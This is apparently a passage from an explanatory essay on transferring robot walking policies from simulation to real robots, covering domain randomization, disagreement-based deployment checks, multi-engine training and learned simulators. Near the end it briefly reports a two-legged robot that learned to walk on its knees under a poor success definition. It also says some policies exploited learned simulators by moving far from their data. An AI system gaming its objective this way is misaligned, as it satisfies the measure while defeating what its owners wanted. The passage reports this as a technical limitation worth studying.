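All three methods worked on the real humanoid when it walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. The team then fitted different feet that added 3 kilograms each, attached extra batteries and had the robot walk on a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick. The robot fell with every policy trained using domain randomization. Policies trained with random torques had mixed results, and every policy trained with random networks crossed the mat.

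This approach still assumes that the missing effect acts like a force and stays within limits chosen by the engineer. At 0.2 radians, the simulated springs pulled as hard as the largest joint disturbance in training, and further out they pulled harder. The networks don't imitate a faulty camera, and because they mostly respond to the robot's present state, they are poorly suited to effects that build up over an hour, such as heat.

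### Checking for unfamiliar conditions before deployment

Engineers can also try to detect that a policy is unprepared. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use disagreement among several value networks as a warning. Their procedure widens the range only as far as recordings from the real system require:

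1. Collect simulated data in a narrow range of worlds and in a slightly wider one.
2. Train the value networks to predict returns accurately on the narrow data and to disagree on the wider data.
3. Run the networks on recordings from the real robot and measure how much they disagree.
4. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold taken from familiar conditions, block deployment, add the wider data to the familiar set, widen the range again and retrain.
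5. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

Danesh and colleagues produce disagreement in step 2 by adding a penalty of exp(−error²/2δ²) on the wider data, where the error is the difference between a network's prediction and its own training target. With δ = 0.01, the penalty is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0.01 for an error of 0.03, so each network learns to be slightly wrong on that data. The networks start from different random weights and tend to be wrong in different ways.

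The team tested this on ANYmal with ten recordings of a safe default policy. After training with up to 1 kilogram added to or removed from the robot's body, the new policy walked stably in simulation, but the value networks' disagreement on the real recordings was above the threshold. Further training with up to 3 kilograms brought it below the threshold. The robot then carried a 3-kilogram load on concrete, carpet and polished stone in 60-second trials without failure.

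These trials show that the approved policy worked, but not that the rejected one would have fallen. The evidence that the warning predicts failure comes from simulations of a four-legged robot, in which the team ran the policies despite the veto. Returns were lower when the networks disagreed more.

Danesh and colleagues also claim, in a proposition, that any parameter outside the training range must change the policy's predicted values by at least a proportional amount. This can't be true in general, because a parameter with no effect on the task leaves every value unchanged. Even when the true values change, several networks may predict the same wrong value. The method therefore assumes that the disagreement trained into the networks extends to whatever is unfamiliar about the real robot.

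The method also needs a safe policy to make the recordings, and the recordings must represent the conditions of use. If a robot is approved using recordings from dry concrete, they won't reveal problems it would have on ice. So far the method varies only one parameter at a time. If the disagreement never falls below the threshold, the team advises stopping and reconsidering the randomization or the data. An engineer could take this as a sign of a missing mechanism but wouldn't learn which one.

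### Training in several physics engines

A physics engine is the software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide. Two engines can produce different motion even with the same masses and friction, because they handle contact and divide up time differently. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to imitate 14 human motions in three engines at once. They then tested it in a fourth, MuJoCo, and counted an attempt as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre.

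| Training engine | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

The paper's abstract highlights the gain of 52.8 percentage points over IsaacSim, but the gain over IsaacGym was only 6.4 points. Picking one engine at random would average 22 per cent, so using all three is a sensible hedge for an engineer who doesn't know which suits the task. Adding an engine doesn't always help, though. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together gave 10.0 per cent, less than Genesis alone.

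The main test used no parameter randomization. In a smaller test on one motion, policies trained in IsaacGym or IsaacSim with randomized parameters succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts in MuJoCo, while policies trained in all three engines succeeded in 100 per cent. A training round took 5.0 seconds with all three engines, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone and 2.1 for IsaacGym alone. Lei and colleagues also randomized parameters when training the policies they ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They report that these policies worked but give no success rates.

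They prove that a mixture of engines has a smaller reality gap than any single engine, assuming that reality lies closer to some mixture than to any one engine. This assumption is demanding. Suppose one engine predicts that a foot will slide 1 centimetre, another predicts 3, and the real foot always slides 2. An even mixture predicts 1 centimetre half the time and 3 the other half, so it is wrong by 1 centimetre every time. A mixture can reduce the largest error if the engines fail in different situations, for example if one models slipping badly and the other models impacts badly. But it can't reproduce bending in the robot's legs if every engine models them as rigid.

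### Simulators learned from real data

Recordings of a real robot include the effects of bending, heat and friction, even if nobody has modeled them. A network trained on these recordings to predict the robot's motion can therefore learn effects that a physics engine leaves out. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes using such networks to train and evaluate policies.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a walking policy for ANYmal this way without a physics simulator. The robot walked for about an hour under an existing policy, choosing random speeds and directions within a safety boundary, and produced 180,000 recorded steps. Five prediction networks with a shared base learned to predict its motion. The new policy then trained on imagined motion with the reward

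ordinary reward − λ × disagreement among the five predictions.

The penalty discourages the policy from going where the predictions are unreliable. Policies trained with λ at 0.5 or less earned high imagined rewards but collided or failed to walk when tested outside the learned simulator. With λ at 2 or more, they mostly stood still, while a value of 1 worked. The policy trained on the real recordings walked on the robot, though Li and colleagues give no success rate for it. They acknowledge that a policy trained this way can't explore beyond its data.

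Singh found a gap of this kind while auditing the same family of simulators. The published recording, itself made in simulation, contained 10,000 steps of walking and no falls. Networks trained on it predicted a fall in at most 0.2 per cent of imagined episodes, but the policies trained inside those networks fell in all 80 episodes when run in a separate physics model. The policies had learned to move in ways far from anything in the recording, and the networks had no examples of what goes wrong with such movements.

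Disagreement among the predictions ranked their errors well, so an engineer could use it to find the less reliable ones. An engineer could not use it to judge how wrong they were, because only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate.

Running a trusted walking policy inside each learned simulator was a more useful check. Across 19 related simulators, two measures from this test correlated with how well each simulator's policy later walked (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84). Short-horizon prediction error ranked the simulators partly in reverse. Singh cautions that the test may only measure how far each simulator had drifted from the original. The test also requires a policy that already works.

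Learned simulators can produce accurate policies for simpler tasks. In *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025), a robot arm had to reach 50 positions. A policy trained entirely in a learned simulator missed by 1.9 millimetres on average, compared with 4.6 millimetres for one trained in the original physics simulator. Since the learned simulator imitates the original, this result doesn't show that it captured any physics the original lacked. The team separately trained the learned simulator further on recordings of a real cube being tossed, which could correct its contact physics.

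All these methods assume that the recordings show what the robot's actions cause. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) states that learned simulators are beneficial only if this holds. If the robot in the recordings always slowed down before turning, a network might predict a turn whenever the robot slows down. A policy trained in that network could learn to brake when it should steer.

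### What someone still has to predict

Training on many simulated worlds removes the need for one kind of forecast, but it doesn't replace forecasting entirely. An engineer who trains a robot for friction coefficients between 0.3 and 1.2 doesn't have to predict which value the robot will meet on a given day, and a policy with memory can estimate it during operation.

An engineer who randomizes friction over a range assumes that real friction will stay within it and that a single coefficient describes friction well enough. Random neural networks can stand in for some unknown forces, but people still choose how strong those forces can be.

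Someone must also decide what counts as success, and a wide simulated range can make a poor definition more harmful. The two-legged robot that learned to walk on its knees would not have learned from more varied simulations that its owners wanted it to walk on its feet.

Defenders of broad training can reply that policies sometimes work in conditions nobody simulated. ANYmal walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation after training only on rigid ground. If a policy learns a general skill, such as recovering from a slip, its designers don't need to predict every cause of slipping. The language model that got better at handling tool failures without training on them is another example.

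This reply is right about some missing mechanisms. ANYmal's simulator had no snow, but it did include feet that slipped or landed at an unexpected height. A policy can handle a new cause if the effects resemble those in training and the same response still works. The springs in the humanoid's joints were harder to handle because, at every step, they changed how much each command moved the leg.

Engineers can't easily tell in advance which kind of case they face. ANYmal and the humanoid both trained on rigid ground and were later tested on soft surfaces. Both policies had memory and had trained with varied friction and random pushes. ANYmal succeeded, while the humanoid trained with domain randomization fell every time. Four-legged robots balance more easily than two-legged ones, and the humanoid also carried extra weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ground. Still,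 it shows that one robot's success on an unfamiliar surface is weak evidence that another robot will succeed, even on a similar surface.

Published successes may also give too favourable a picture, since a team has more reason to show a robot crossing snow than falling in it. Tests that deliberately leave a mechanism out of training are more informative, because the team chooses the condition before seeing the result. In the tests with the joint springs and the unseen physics engine, parameter randomization alone did badly and a broader kind of variation did better. Even so, the best policies walked at less than half the commanded speed with springs and failed about 44 per cent of the motions in the new engine.
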